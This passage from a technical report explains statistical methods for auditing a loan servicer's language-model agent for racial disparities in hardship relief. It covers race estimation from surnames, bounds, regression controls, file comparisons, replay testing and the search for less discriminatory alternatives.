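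The bracket can fail much more badly when the conditions conflict. Chen and colleagues give an example with a rich and a poor neighbourhood of 100 people each. The advantaged group makes up 70 people in the rich neighbourhood and 30 in the poor one. The lender approves 70% of the advantaged group and 80% of the disadvantaged group in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% and 30% in the poor one. The disadvantaged group has the higher approval rate in each neighbourhood but lives mostly in the poor one, so its overall approval rate is 10 points lower. A cutoff gives a gap of 46 points. With the same figures, weighting gives 18 points and regression gives 115, which is impossible.

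A servicer could run the same check as Elzayn and colleagues on borrowers whose race it knows, such as car-loan customers who also have a mortgage with the same lender. The auditor would compare the outcomes of Black and white borrowers within each band of race estimates, then compare borrowers with high and low estimates within each race. A few hundred borrowers may be too few to show the direction of either difference.

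All of this assumes the probabilities are right on average at every level. Suppose the estimates in case A are 0.8 and 0.2, but the true Black shares of the two halves are 0.7 and 0.3. The offer rates become 36% and 44%, and regression gives a gap of 13 points instead of 20. If the true shares are 0.7 and 0.1, both estimates are too high by the same amount, and regression still gives 20. The accuracy of the regression depends on whether the difference between the high and low estimates is right.

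### Bounds that need no assumption about the agent

An auditor who makes no assumptions about how the agent works can still calculate the largest and smallest gaps that fit the records. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) gives formulas for these bounds and proves that they can't be tightened without further assumptions.

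Counting people in case A shows how the method works. The 0.8 half has 400 Black borrowers, 100 white borrowers and 170 offers. Black borrowers received between 70 and 170 of those offers, because the 100 white borrowers could have received at most 100. The 0.2 half has 100 Black borrowers, 400 white borrowers and 230 offers, and Black borrowers received between 0 and 100 of them.

Across the portfolio, Black borrowers therefore received between 70 and 270 of the 400 offers, a rate of 14% to 54%. White borrowers received the rest, so their rate is 66% if the Black rate is 14%, and 26% if it is 54%. Black borrowers could be anywhere from 52 percentage points behind to 28 points ahead. A larger sample with the same offer rates would give the same range, because its width comes from not knowing which borrowers are Black.

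Better race estimates narrow the bounds considerably. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05 and the agent behaved as in case A, the bounds would run from 8 to 28 points, which would establish, without any assumptions about the agent, that Black borrowers did worse. But BISG is rarely that certain about Black borrowers, as the CFPB's mortgage test showed.

Kallus and colleagues tried the bounds on 14,903 mortgage applications from people with incomes up to $100,000. They estimated race from county, income or both, since the public data had no surnames. Every interval contained the true gap, but all were fairly wide and none ruled out a gap of zero. County was more informative than income, and using both added little. Elzayn and colleagues also found the bounds too wide to establish even which group the IRS audited more.

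The bounds can be informative when the evidence about race is strong. Kallus and colleagues also studied a formula for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner, in 4,891 patients. They used genetic markers related to both race and the dose a patient needs. Among patients who needed a high dose, the bounds established that the formula was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others. A servicer has no comparable evidence on file, but its auditor should still calculate the bounds because they show how much of a reported gap depends on the estimator's assumption.

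### BIRDiE

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) presents a more recent method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which uses surnames to estimate the effect of race. It starts with BISG's probabilities. Its main assumption is that a surname has no bearing on the outcome once race, place and any other recorded characteristics in the model are fixed. Under this assumption, two Black borrowers on the same street with the same recorded characteristics would have the same chance of an offer, whether their name is Washington or Smith.

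Under this assumption, differences between surnames reveal differences between races. Suppose that in one neighbourhood 90% of borrowers called Washington are Black and 32% of them get an offer. Of those called Miller, 20% are Black and 46% get an offer. If *x* is the offer rate for Black borrowers there and *y* the rate for white borrowers, then:

0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 0.32

0.2*x* + 0.8*y* = 0.46

The only solution is *x* = 30% and *y* = 50%. With thousands of surnames, there are far more equations than unknowns, and no solution fits them all exactly because of chance variation. Ordinary regression can find the best fit within each neighbourhood, but it may produce rates that are negative or above 100%. BIRDiE keeps every rate between 0% and 100%. The version that McCartan and colleagues recommend also pools information across places, which helps where a neighbourhood has few borrowers of one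 race.

For large samples, BIRDiE reaches its answer by repeating two steps. It first estimates each race's offer rate from the current race probabilities. It then uses those rates to update the probabilities, because the outcome itself says something about race if the agent treats races differently. With the true rates from case A, a borrower in the 0.8 half who got an offer has a probability of being Black of:

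(0.8 × 0.30) ÷ (0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50) = 0.71

For a borrower in the same half who got no offer, the probability is 0.85. Weighting by the updated probabilities gives the correct gap of 20 points, while the original ones gave 7.2.

BIRDiE also relies on weaker assumptions than the simple regression on the whole portfolio, because it allows outcomes to vary by place. If an agent is less generous to everyone in poorer neighbourhoods, and Black borrowers are more likely to live there, the simple regression overstates the gap. BIRDiE avoids this error by comparing outcomes for borrowers with different surnames within the same area.

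McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a random sample of one million North Carolina voters, whose race and party are on record. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. Weighting gave a gap of only 24.1 points, assigning each voter to the most probable race gave 32.5, and BIRDiE gave 48.5. BIRDiE's error was 80% smaller than weighting's here, and up to 84% smaller across their comparisons of party registration by race.

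Locating voters by census block instead of county raised the share whose race BISG identified correctly from 76.2% to 79.6%, but BIRDiE's estimates of party registration were about equally good with either. Probabilities that are right on average seem to matter more for measuring a gap than probabilities that identify individuals well.

Surnames can also be related to an outcome through country of origin, especially within BISG's broad Asian category. McCartan and colleagues tested whether this mattered by sorting surnames into nine groups by origin and adding the groups to the model. The estimated registration rates changed by one percentage point on average and by 3.6 points at most. An auditor can run the same check on hardship plans.

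### An agent that reads the surname

The voter test favours BIRDiE because voters choose their own party, so nobody else makes that choice after seeing their surname. A servicing agent does have the borrower's surname when it decides which plans to offer. If it offers fewer plans to Black borrowers called Washington than to Black borrowers called Smith on the same street, the surname affects the outcome even with race and place fixed, which violates BIRDiE's assumption.

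McCartan and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination by name breaks the assumption. This report extends the point to language model agents by reasoning from that assumption, without testing BIRDiE on an agent's decisions. Case B shows the likely size of the error. If the cue is the surname, BIRDiE will attribute the agent's reaction to race and report a gap of about 33 points, when the true gap is 12.

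The error can also hide a gap. Suppose an agent behaves as in case A but, because it favours distinctively Black surnames, adds 12 points to the chance of an offer for everyone in the 0.8 half. The offer rates in that half become 42% for Black borrowers and 62% for white ones, or 46% overall, which is the same as the overall rate in the other half. The cutoff method, weighting and regression all give a gap of zero, as would BIRDiE if the halves differed only in surname, but the true gap is 12.8 points. Such an agent is plausible, since Lukk found that models rated appeals for help slightly higher when they came with Black names.

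McCartan and colleagues recommend weighting for algorithms on the condition that the race estimate includes all the information the algorithm uses. A simple scoring formula based on surname and address would meet this condition. A servicing agent reads the borrower's name, but it also reads the borrower's letter, the payment history and the staff notes, none of which BISG uses. To add them, an auditor would need to know how each one varies by race, and the census has no data on writing style.

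This also affects agents that ignore names. The agent described earlier favours borrowers who attach proof of hardship, whatever their surname, so it treats Black borrowers worse if they attach proof less often. If Black borrowers also attach proof less often than other borrowers with the same surname and address, weighting will understate the gap. BIRDiE would be more accurate, as long as attaching proof is unrelated to surname among borrowers of the same race in the same place.

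Matched tests can help an auditor choose between the BIRDiE and weighted estimates. If the agent passes an equivalence test on surnames, the auditor has some reason to trust BIRDiE, although surnames may still be related to income or country of origin. If the agent clearly treats borrowers with distinctively Black surnames worse, BIRDiE's estimate is more likely to be too high, and the auditor should report it beside the weighted one. In either case, the auditor should not publish only the estimate that looks better for the servicer.

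The auditor could also rerun the stored requests with every surname replaced by the same neutral placeholder and apply BIRDiE to the new decisions. The agent could no longer react to the surname, so the assumption would be more plausible. This would estimate the gap that remains without surnames, which is useful for finding a cause but is not the gap that borrowers experienced.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues propose a method that blends census data with a lender's own records. It assumes that surname is unrelated to both outcome and place once race is known. An agent that reads names would break that assumption too. Their second method trains a model on people whose race is known, with the outcome and the original race estimate among its inputs. It does not need the same assumption about surnames, but it needs enough borrowers of known race who resemble those whose race is unknown.

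### The loss of precision

Even when regression gives the right answer on average, it is less precise than a comparison of borrowers whose race is known. In case A, the auditor divides the difference between the two halves by 0.6, which makes the margin of error larger by the same factor, 1 ÷ 0.6. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the auditor needs about 1 ÷ 0.6², or 2.8, times as many borrowers to get the same precision.

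With 1,000 borrowers of known race, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point gap would be about ±6 points, compared with about ±10 using the regression. A servicer that would need 2,000 requests with race on file needs roughly 5,600 without it, and a small lender may not receive that many in a year.

Weighting can look more accurate than it is. In case A, it gives a gap of 7.2 points, plus or minus 3.6. That interval is much narrower than the regression's, but the true gap is 20 points, far outside it. The interval reflects chance variation in who got an offer but not the error in the method.

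If a race estimate is right on average at every level, regression needs roughly 1 ÷ correlation² times as many borrowers as it would with true race, where the correlation is between the estimate and true race. That correlation is 0.6 in the invented portfolio. In the CFPB's mortgage test it was 0.70 for Black applicants, which implies about twice as many borrowers, and 0.81 for Hispanic applicants, which implies about one and a half times as many. For Native American applicants it was 0.06, which implies about 280 times as many, a requirement few servicers could meet.

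Under the same condition, the ratio of the weighted gap to the regression gap also equals the square of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.70, the weighted gap is about half the regression gap. An auditor can therefore predict the ratio of the two estimates before looking at any outcomes.

### The dispute over Ally

The choice of estimator had large consequences in the government's case against Ally, which bought car loans from dealers. According to the CFPB's *Ally settlement administrator will contact eligible borrowers soon*, Ally let dealers mark up a customer's interest rate at their discretion and paid them for doing so. The CFPB and the Justice Department concluded that this policy caused more than 235,000 Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers to pay higher rates between April 2011 and December 2013. In the 2013 settlement, Ally agreed to pay $80 million in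 damages (about $340 per borrower) and $18 million in penalties.

The trade magazine F&I and Showroom reported that the Justice Department reviewed more than 1.21 million loans. Ally's customers had never stated their race, so nobody could compare the estimated gaps with the true ones.

The American Financial Services Association, a trade group for lenders, commissioned a study of BISG from the consultancy Charles River Associates. The study, released in November 2014, found "significant bias and estimation error", as quoted in *The Regulatory Landscape for Indirect Auto Lenders After Ally*. With a cutoff of 80%, the method correctly identified African Americans less than 25% of the time, according to WardsAuto's *Study Challenges Government Lending Disparity Allegations*. The study also found that using the probabilities without a cutoff overstated the gaps and the harm, and gave no way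 to tell which contracts belonged to the people harmed.

Staff of the House Financial Services Committee also wrote that the CFPB had based its case on statistics from a flawed method rather than on evidence of actual discrimination. American Banker's *CFPB Overestimates Potential Discrimination, Documents Show* reported concern among observers and former officials that overestimates could lead to refunds for white borrowers.

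The 25% figure is the weaker part of the industry's case because it concerns how well a cutoff identifies individuals, and the CFPB did not use a cutoff. A method can also estimate a gap well even if it identifies few people with confidence. Poor identification matters more for compensation, because the money has to go to particular people.

The claim that the gaps were too large is more serious and has some support from outside the industry. Kallus and colleagues cite Zhang's work on mortgages, which also found that assigning people an estimated race tends to overstate gaps. But not every method that uses probabilities overstates them. Weighting would have understated the gap if dealers, who usually met their customers, charged Black customers more than white customers with the same surname and address. Regression would have overstated it if dealers in heavily Black neighbourhoods charged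 everyone more. Without the race of at least some of Ally's borrowers, neither side could show which pattern was stronger, and because the case settled, no court had to decide.

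## Comparing how actual borrowers were treated

An auditor can use production logs to compare how the agent treated the people who actually wrote to it. The auditor first decides whom to include, then compares raw rates, adjusts them for legitimate differences between borrowers, and finally reads individual files. For simplicity, suppose the servicer knows each borrower's race. If it had only estimates, the auditor would calculate the same rates by weighting or regression.

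### Who was eligible for which decision

Federal rules require mortgage lenders to keep a register of loan applications, so an auditor of lending starts with a ready-made list. No such list exists for servicing, as RATA Associates points out, and reasonable analysts will define the population differently, so the auditor needs a written definition of the population for each type of decision. For deferrals, it could be everyone who asked for help in the past 12 months and, on the day of their first message, was less than 60 days late and had not had a deferral in the previous year. For waivers of late fees, it should be everyone who paid or owed a late fee, including people who never asked for a waiver.

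Auditors should use account records and the servicer's policy to decide which borrowers to compare, never the agent's finding that someone was ineligible. Suppose some borrowers write when they are 45 days late, and the agent takes 16 days to answer. They are then 61 days late, and the agent records them as ineligible. If the auditor excludes them for that reason, the comparison leaves out the borrowers whom the delay hurt most.

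The agent may also have missed some requests for help. For example, it might have filed "can you give me till the 15th?" as a question about due dates. The auditor can check for this by having people read a random sample of the messages that the agent did not classify as requests for help.

### Raw rates and the four-fifths rule

If the agent offers a deferral to 60% of eligible Black borrowers and 70% of eligible white borrowers, the gap is ten percentage points. The adverse impact ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, is 0.86. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, describe this ratio as the most common way to assess the fairness of lending algorithms. Many analysts treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. This "four-fifths rule" comes from 1978 federal hiring guidelines, under which smaller differences can also matter if they are both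 statistically and practically significant.

The rule gives odd results when nearly everyone or hardly anyone receives the outcome:

| Relief | Black borrowers | White borrowers | Gap | Adverse impact ratio | Ratio of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the balance forgiven | 2.0% | 2.6% | 0.6 points | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| Deferral | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 0.86 | 1.33 |
| Late fee waived | 90% | 99% | 9 points | 0.91 | 10 |

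Forgiveness is the only outcome that fails the four-fifths test, although it has by far the smallest gap between groups. Its refusal rates are 98.0% and 97.4%, so the approval rates are 2.0% and 2.6%, a ratio of about 0.77. Fee waivers pass the test easily, even though Black borrowers are ten times as likely not to receive one.

The gap in forgiveness rates, though smaller, could cost borrowers more than the gap in waiver rates. If forgiveness is worth $5,000 and a late fee is $25, the gap in forgiveness costs every 1,000 Black borrowers a total of $30,000, and the gap in waivers costs them $2,250. An auditor should report both rates, the gap between them, and the dollar value of the relief, and should use the ratio of the rates only alongside those figures.

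A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With 1,000 borrowers in each group, rates of 2.0% and 2.6% mean 20 people against 26, and chance would produce such a gap about 37% of the time. With 10,000 in each group, it would do so about 0.5% of the time. The ratio of the two rates is 0.77 in both cases. Even with the larger groups, the ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.92, so the auditor could be fairly sure that a gap exists but not that the true ratio is below four-fifths.

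A significant gap might have a legitimate explanation. Coots and colleagues make this objection to adverse impact ratios in lending, where a lower approval rate may reflect greater credit risk. In servicing, the groups may differ in how late their payments are or in the kind of hardship they have.

### Adding legitimate control variables

Suppose the agent offers a deferral to 90% of borrowers who are less than 30 days late and to 60% of those who are 30 to 59 days late, whatever their race. If 60% of white borrowers and 40% of Black borrowers are in the first group, the agent offers deferrals to 78% of white borrowers and 72% of Black borrowers overall. The six-point gap disappears when the auditor compares borrowers who are equally late.

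With several such factors, the auditor can use a regression:

offer = *a* + *b* × Black + *c* × days late + *d* × type of hardship + …

"Offer" is 1 if the borrower received an offer and 0 otherwise, and "Black" is 1 for Black borrowers and 0 for white ones. The coefficient *b* is the gap between Black and white borrowers who are alike on the other factors.

The controls that lenders use for new loans, such as the size of the down payment, explain little about a hardship decision. RATA Associates suggests controlling for payment history, the reason for the hardship, income at the time of the request, earlier relief, and the investor that owns the loan. The investor matters because lenders often sell loans, and the new owner's contract may limit what the servicer can offer, so two borrowers with identical accounts can be eligible for different plans. An auditor who ignores this may report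 a gap that comes from the contracts. But if Black borrowers' loans are more often owned by strict investors, controlling for the investor hides that difference, so the auditor should also report each group's mix of investors.

The way the servicer measured a factor matters as much as the choice of factor.

| Factor | Safer measure | Measure that could hide discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears | Days late at the first message | Days late when the agent decided |
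| Hardship | Cause and length in the borrower's own words, scored without knowing the group | The agent's summary |
| Income | Stated income, with a marker for whether anyone verified it | Verified income only, if the agent chose whom to ask for proof |
| Investor rules | The written rules for that loan on that date | A note that "the investor won't allow it" |
| Past conduct | Payments made and missed | A "cooperative borrower" score |

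### When a control hides discrimination

Suppose the agent labels each borrower "cooperative" or "uncooperative" after the first exchange. It later offers deferrals to 80% of the cooperative borrowers and 40% of the others. Black and white borrowers behave alike, but the agent calls 75% of white borrowers cooperative and only 50% of Black borrowers. As a result, it offers deferrals to 70% of white borrowers and 60% of Black borrowers.

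Among borrowers with the same label, race makes no difference. A regression that includes the label will therefore show no gap, even though the agent's biased labelling causes the entire ten-point gap. The label is part of the treatment the auditor is trying to measure, so the auditor cannot treat it as a neutral fact about the borrower.

The auditor can test the agent's cooperation label by comparing it across groups. Two people could then read the same exchanges with names removed and judge who cooperated. If the agent's labels differ between groups but the readers' judgments don't, the label should stay out of the regression. Even an accurate label can be a bad control, because the agent's treatment of borrowers can affect whether they cooperate. For example, a borrower who stops replying after a threat of repossession will look uncooperative.

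Leaving out a legitimate factor causes the opposite problem. The OCC tells examiners to ask whether a missing factor is closely correlated with the protected attribute, whether it strongly affects the outcome, and whether the bank applied it systematically. A factor that staff considered in three files out of 2,000 does not belong in the model.

Controlling for every factor can also mislead. Coots and colleagues point out that if a lending model never uses race, a regression that includes all of its inputs will correctly find no separate effect of race. The model could still burden one group by weighing those inputs wrongly. Likewise, an agent that ignores names but gives too much weight to attached pay slips will show no gap once the auditor controls for pay slips. Adding factors one at a time and reporting each result is more informative. If a gap of ten points falls to eight after controlling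 for arrears, and then to one after adding pay slips, the auditor should look closely at how the agent uses pay slips.

### Repeated requests and waiting times

A borrower may ask for help several times, and treating each request as separate can give a misleading comparison of deferral rates. Suppose 100 white borrowers ask once and 60 get a deferral. Of 100 Black borrowers, 30 get one on the first request, the other 70 ask again, and 30 of those succeed. The final rate is 60% for both groups, but the rate per request is 60% for white borrowers and about 35% for Black borrowers, who made 170 requests. The auditor should report both the first result and the final result for each borrower, because having to ask twice is a disadvantage that the final rate alone doesn't show.

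Repeated requests also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because one person's requests tend to have similar results. If each borrower makes *m* requests and the correlation between their results is *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

If 2,000 borrowers make three requests each and the correlation is 0.5, the factor is 2. Their 6,000 requests carry about as much information as 3,000 independent ones, so the margin of error is 1.4 times as wide as a simple calculation gives. Statistical software can correct for this if the auditor groups the requests by borrower.

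To compare waiting times, an auditor needs a method that can use requests still open on the audit date. Suppose the agent decides 50 of 100 requests within five days. Another ten arrived only five days before the audit and are still open. Of the remaining 40, the agent decides 20 by day 10. The estimated share still waiting after ten days is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. This calculation, the Kaplan–Meier method, uses each request for as long as the auditor could observe it. An auditor who counted only the 70 decided requests would conclude that 71% of borrowers got an answer within five days, when the true figure is 50%.

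The log-rank test compares the resulting curves for two groups. If some borrowers lose the car or give up before receiving a decision, the auditor should count these endings separately rather than treat the requests as still open. The auditor can also calculate the share of borrowers who got an answer while they still qualified for a deferral. After a 16-day wait, the car-loan borrower would no longer qualify, but someone who wrote when ten days late still would.

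### Reading files for comparable borrowers

Statistics can show a pattern across borrowers without showing how each one was treated. After modelling, the OCC has examiners read files to find errors in the data and factors the model left out. It also warns them against dismissing a statistical result based only on a manual review.

The OCC, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators described a method for comparing the treatment of actual applicants in *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures* (2009). Examiners take refused applicants from the protected group and approved applicants from the comparison group, usually from the past 12 months. They keep only marginal cases, meaning applicants who were neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. For each reason for refusal, they rank the refused applicants from strongest to weakest and use the strongest as the benchmark.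 Any approved applicant who looks no better qualified than the benchmark is an "overlap", and the lender has to explain the difference in treatment.

The car-loan servicer could apply this to borrowers the agent refused because their hardship might not be temporary. Suppose none of them sent proof, and the auditor ranks them by how soon they expect their full income to return.

| Refused Black borrowers | Approved white borrowers who were no better placed |
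|---|---|
| A, income returns in 3 weeks (benchmark) | D (5 weeks) and E (7 weeks) |
| B, income returns in 6 weeks | E (7 weeks) |
| C, income returns in 12 weeks | None |

The examiners must also adjust for help that only some applicants received. In the procedures' example, a lender counts a white applicant's overtime, which brings debt payments down to 42% of income. It ignores a Black applicant's overtime and refuses the loan at 46%. Examiners should instead use 41%, the Black applicant's figure with overtime included. Similarly, if the agent asked a white borrower for an employer's letter but never asked borrower A, and the white borrower sent one only because of that request, the auditor should not count the letter in the white borrower's favour when comparing the two.

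*Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures Appendix* (2009) sets the number of files to review:

| Group | Files available | Files to review |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, protected group | 5 to 50 | All |
| | 51 to 150 | 51 to 100 |
| | More than 150 | 75 to 150 |
| Approved, comparison group | 20 to 50 | 20 to 50 |
| | 51 to 250 | 51 to 125 |
| | More than 250 | 100 to 300 |

The approved sample also cannot exceed five times the refused sample. A separate table for comparing terms allows up to 75 protected-group borrowers and 100 others. It suits an agent that gives almost everyone a plan but varies the terms. Because examiners deliberately choose marginal cases, the share of overlaps in a sample is not a reliable estimate of the share in the whole portfolio.

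The OCC generally advises against a file comparison when the minimum numbers aren't met, but it makes exceptions, such as for a bank that approved almost all of 100 white applicants and refused all four Black applicants. A single clear instance of different treatment counts as an apparent violation, even if it rests on two files.

### What changes for servicing

The 2009 method assumes that someone applied and the lender said yes or no. Many borrowers who go without relief never receive a refusal, so the auditor should include those whom the agent ignored, sent to the collections script, or asked for a document and then dropped. The auditor also has to compare loans under the same investor's rules.

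Marginal cases need a new definition as well. RATA Associates suggests counting borrowers who are near an eligibility limit or whose hardship someone could reasonably have documented either way. Several signs in the 2009 appendix carry over easily, such as a refusal that followed a failure to obtain necessary information, or an approval that skipped a required check. Examiners also look for refusals that came faster than an underwriter would normally need, but this sign is hard to apply to an agent, which may answer everybody in seconds.

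When a loan file doesn't record race, the 2009 procedures let examiners select files by Hispanic or Asian surname, presuming that the lender noticed the name. This presumption suits an agent well because the surname is in the text it reads. Surnames identify fewer Black borrowers, so the auditor could instead select files with a high estimated probability that the borrower is Black, though these borrowers may not be typical.

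The appendix also describes how to judge a lender's explanations. "Close calls" can explain different results for applicants with different strengths, but not for identical applicants. A lender that blames random inconsistency must show that similar applicants in the protected group received the better treatment about as often as other applicants did. A servicer whose agent gives different results from run to run is likely to offer this explanation, which the auditor can test by rerunning the stored requests.

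### The profit-based test

Coots and colleagues used a different comparison to audit a large US online lending platform. They had data on 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including every variable in the platform's risk model, which did not use race or gender. The platform had estimated borrowers' race with BISG and their gender from first names, and the researchers used the resulting probabilities as weights.

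If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to each group should earn about the same return. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender charged its members too much for the risk they posed. Coots and colleagues measured this with the internal rate of return, which is the annual rate *r* that satisfies:

amount lent = sum of [payment in month *t* ÷ (1 + *r*)^(*t*/12)]

Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men earned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. By this measure, Black borrowers and men paid less than their risk warranted, and women paid more relative to their risk than men did.

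Coots and colleagues checked other explanations for the low actual returns on loans to Black and male borrowers. The platform sought higher returns on riskier loans, but these borrowers were among the groups with the highest target returns, so the targets could not explain the pattern. The pattern also remained in a simulation where everyone accepted the first loan they were approved for, so it did not seem to arise from these borrowers being better at turning down bad offers.

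The most likely cause was error in the risk model. The platform withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues built a similar model from the same variables. Their model underestimated default rates for Black borrowers and overestimated them for women. Adding race and gender corrected these errors, but the law forbids lenders to use such a model, and using it would have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by three percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points.

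The test covers only the price of loans that the platform made. A lender could refuse minority applicants at random and still pass, as long as it charged the rest fairly. Coots and colleagues also note that estimating borrowers' race may have made the differences between racial groups look smaller than they were.

A profit test could work for servicing decisions in which the agent sets a price, such as the interest rate on a restructured loan or the amount it accepts to settle a debt. A deferral has no comparable price, so the auditor could instead compare how many borrowers in each group resumed payments afterward. That comparison can mislead even when the agent applies one standard to everyone.

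Suppose the agent grants deferrals to all borrowers with at least a 60% chance of resuming payments. Half of the qualifying white borrowers have a 95% chance and half have a 65% chance, so 80% resume. Among qualifying Black borrowers, a quarter have a 95% chance and the rest have a 65% chance, so 72.5% resume. The lower rate makes the agent look more lenient with Black borrowers, although it applied the same standard to both groups. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. The average depends on borrowers far above the cutoff, but discrimination would show up among those close to it.

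Profit is also a doubtful measure of whether an agent grants hardship relief fairly, because the agent could earn the same return from two groups by offering one group hardship plans and repossessing the other's cars.

### Replaying real requests

To find the cause of a gap in treatment, an auditor can rerun stored requests on a test copy of the agent, changing one cue at a time. Apart from that change, each rerun uses the inputs and model version recorded in the logs.

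The auditor should first run every request several times without changes. Suppose the logs show a ten-point gap in deferrals between white and Black borrowers, and the replays give these results:

| Version of the requests | Gap |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 points |
| Names masked | 6 points |
| Names and addresses masked | 6 points |
| Names and addresses masked, letters in one plain style | 2 points |

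The comparison starts with a gap of nine points because the logs include chance variation and staff edits to the agent's drafts. Names account for about three points and writing style for about four, while addresses seem to make no difference. The other two points may come from the facts of the cases or from a cue that remains. These shares can depend on the order in which the changes are made, so the auditor should try another order before relying on them.

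If the auditor masks a name, the agent might treat the blank as a sign of a faulty record and refuse everybody, which would shrink the gap for the wrong reason. Swapping avoids this by giving a Black borrower's file a distinctively white name, and a white borrower's file a distinctively Black one. As in the matched tests, a replacement address should be in the same state and in an area with similar incomes. The auditor also has to change the name wherever it appears, including in email addresses and signatures. Rewriting the style of borrowers' letters is the riskiest change, since Priest found that models sometimes altered the facts when they rewrote complaints. People should check that each rewritten letter still gives the same dates and amounts.

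Replays can also show whether random inconsistency explains a difference in how two borrowers were treated. Suppose the agent refused borrower A a deferral. In 20 replays under A's original name, it grants four deferrals, and in 20 more under a white name, it grants 13. Chance would produce a difference this large only about 1% of the time, so random inconsistency is a poor explanation. It would be a good explanation if the agent had granted nine deferrals under each name. An auditor who replays hundreds of pairs should correct for the number of comparisons.

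Long conversations are harder to replay because the agent may ask a new question that the borrower's stored answer doesn't fit. The auditor can instead replay one turn at a time, giving the agent the real conversation up to that point and comparing only its next reply. But the earlier turns may already carry the effects of discrimination, such as a note that calls the borrower "uncooperative". The auditor can check whether discrimination began in those turns by removing the agent's notes and replaying the first message separately.

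### Four patterns and what they suggest

If an agent treats a borrower differently when a tester changes only cues about the borrower's group, that raises the question of disparate treatment. If the agent doesn't react to those cues but a comparison of actual borrowers still shows a gap between groups, the gap may point to disparate impact.

| Reaction to a cue | Gap among real borrowers | What it suggests | What to check next |
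|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | The reaction probably contributes to the gap, but other causes may too | How much of the gap remains in replays without the cue |
| Present | Absent | Something offsets the reaction, few borrowers have the cue, or errors in the race estimates hide the gap | Borrowers with the cue, compared with similar borrowers without it |
| Absent | Present | A neutral practice, real differences between cases, decisions by staff, or a cue that the tests missed | Which control or step in the process accounts for the gap |
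| Absent | Absent | No sign of discrimination in this outcome | Whether both tests could have detected a gap large enough to matter |

The auditor should record a disparity as "absent" only if the result passed an equivalence test. A non-significant result is not enough. Comparisons of real borrowers will often fail this test because using estimated race makes them less precise, and the auditor should then record the result as "unknown".

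The pattern can also differ from one outcome to another, so the auditor should classify each outcome separately.

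## Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

An auditor who finds a gap can look for another version of the agent that meets the servicer's needs about as well and has a smaller gap. Where disparate-impact law still applies, refusing to adopt such a version can make the servicer liable. Most research on how to search for alternatives concerns credit-scoring models, which predict whether an applicant will repay. Much of it also applies to agents, but a servicer usually rents its language model and cannot retrain it, so the servicer has to search mainly among instructions, tools and procedures.

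### Why equally accurate systems have different gaps

Suppose two agents each decide deferral requests from 100 white and 100 Black borrowers. In each group, 60 borrowers would resume payments after a deferral and 40 would not. Each agent makes 40 mistakes, granting deferrals to 20 borrowers who would not resume payments and refusing 20 who would.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White borrowers wrongly granted, wrongly refused | 20, 0 | 10, 10 |
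| Black borrowers wrongly granted, wrongly refused | 0, 20 | 10, 10 |
| Deferrals to white borrowers | 80 | 60 |
| Deferrals to Black borrowers | 40 | 60 |

The agents are equally accurate and make the same mix of mistakes, so they should cost the servicer about the same. But the first has a gap of 40 percentage points and the second has none.

According to Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, developers can almost always build several equally accurate models, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. This is because many development choices have no single right answer, such as which inputs to use and how to fill in missing data. A developer who compares the models on accuracy alone would need luck to pick the one with the smallest gap between groups. Black and colleagues therefore want the law to require companies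 to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before they deploy one. Rejected borrowers have neither the data nor the access to do this search themselves.

When an agent already makes few mistakes, there is less room to narrow the gap between groups without adding more. Suppose 70 of 100 white borrowers and 60 of 100 Black borrowers would resume payments after a deferral. An agent that granted deferrals to exactly those borrowers would have a ten-point gap. Closing it would mean refusing ten white borrowers who would have resumed payments, or granting deferrals to ten Black borrowers who would not.

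*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) calculates when this trade-off becomes unavoidable. It scores a system by the share of good cases it approves minus a weighted share of the bad cases it approves, with the weight set to 1 here. Refusing the ten white borrowers means approving 120 of 130 good cases and no bad ones, which scores 0.92. For any system that scores below 0.92, some other set of decisions has no gap and scores at least as well. The two agents in the table score only 0.58 on their own borrowers. However, the calculation depends on knowing who will resume payments, so it shows that better decisions exist but not how to find them.

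### How lenders search among scoring models

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about what lenders do. Most of those who described a search used "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model, checks the gap, and repeats with the next input. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those within 1% to 2% of the original's performance.

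Laufer and colleagues tested a simple search that retrains the same kind of model 100 times on random resamples of the data and keeps the one with the smallest gap. They used a standard dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000. On new data, the chosen decision tree had a gap 4.5 points smaller than the average candidate's, and the chosen random forest (a model that combines many trees) had a gap 1.0 point smaller. The random forest also became slightly more accurate, while a third type of model, logistic regression, lost accuracy. On a dataset of only 1,000 German borrowers, the search produced no significant improvement.

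The search chose the candidate random forest with the smallest gap on new data in only 37% of trials. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts should be wary of punishing a company just because it considered and rejected a model that later proved less discriminatory.

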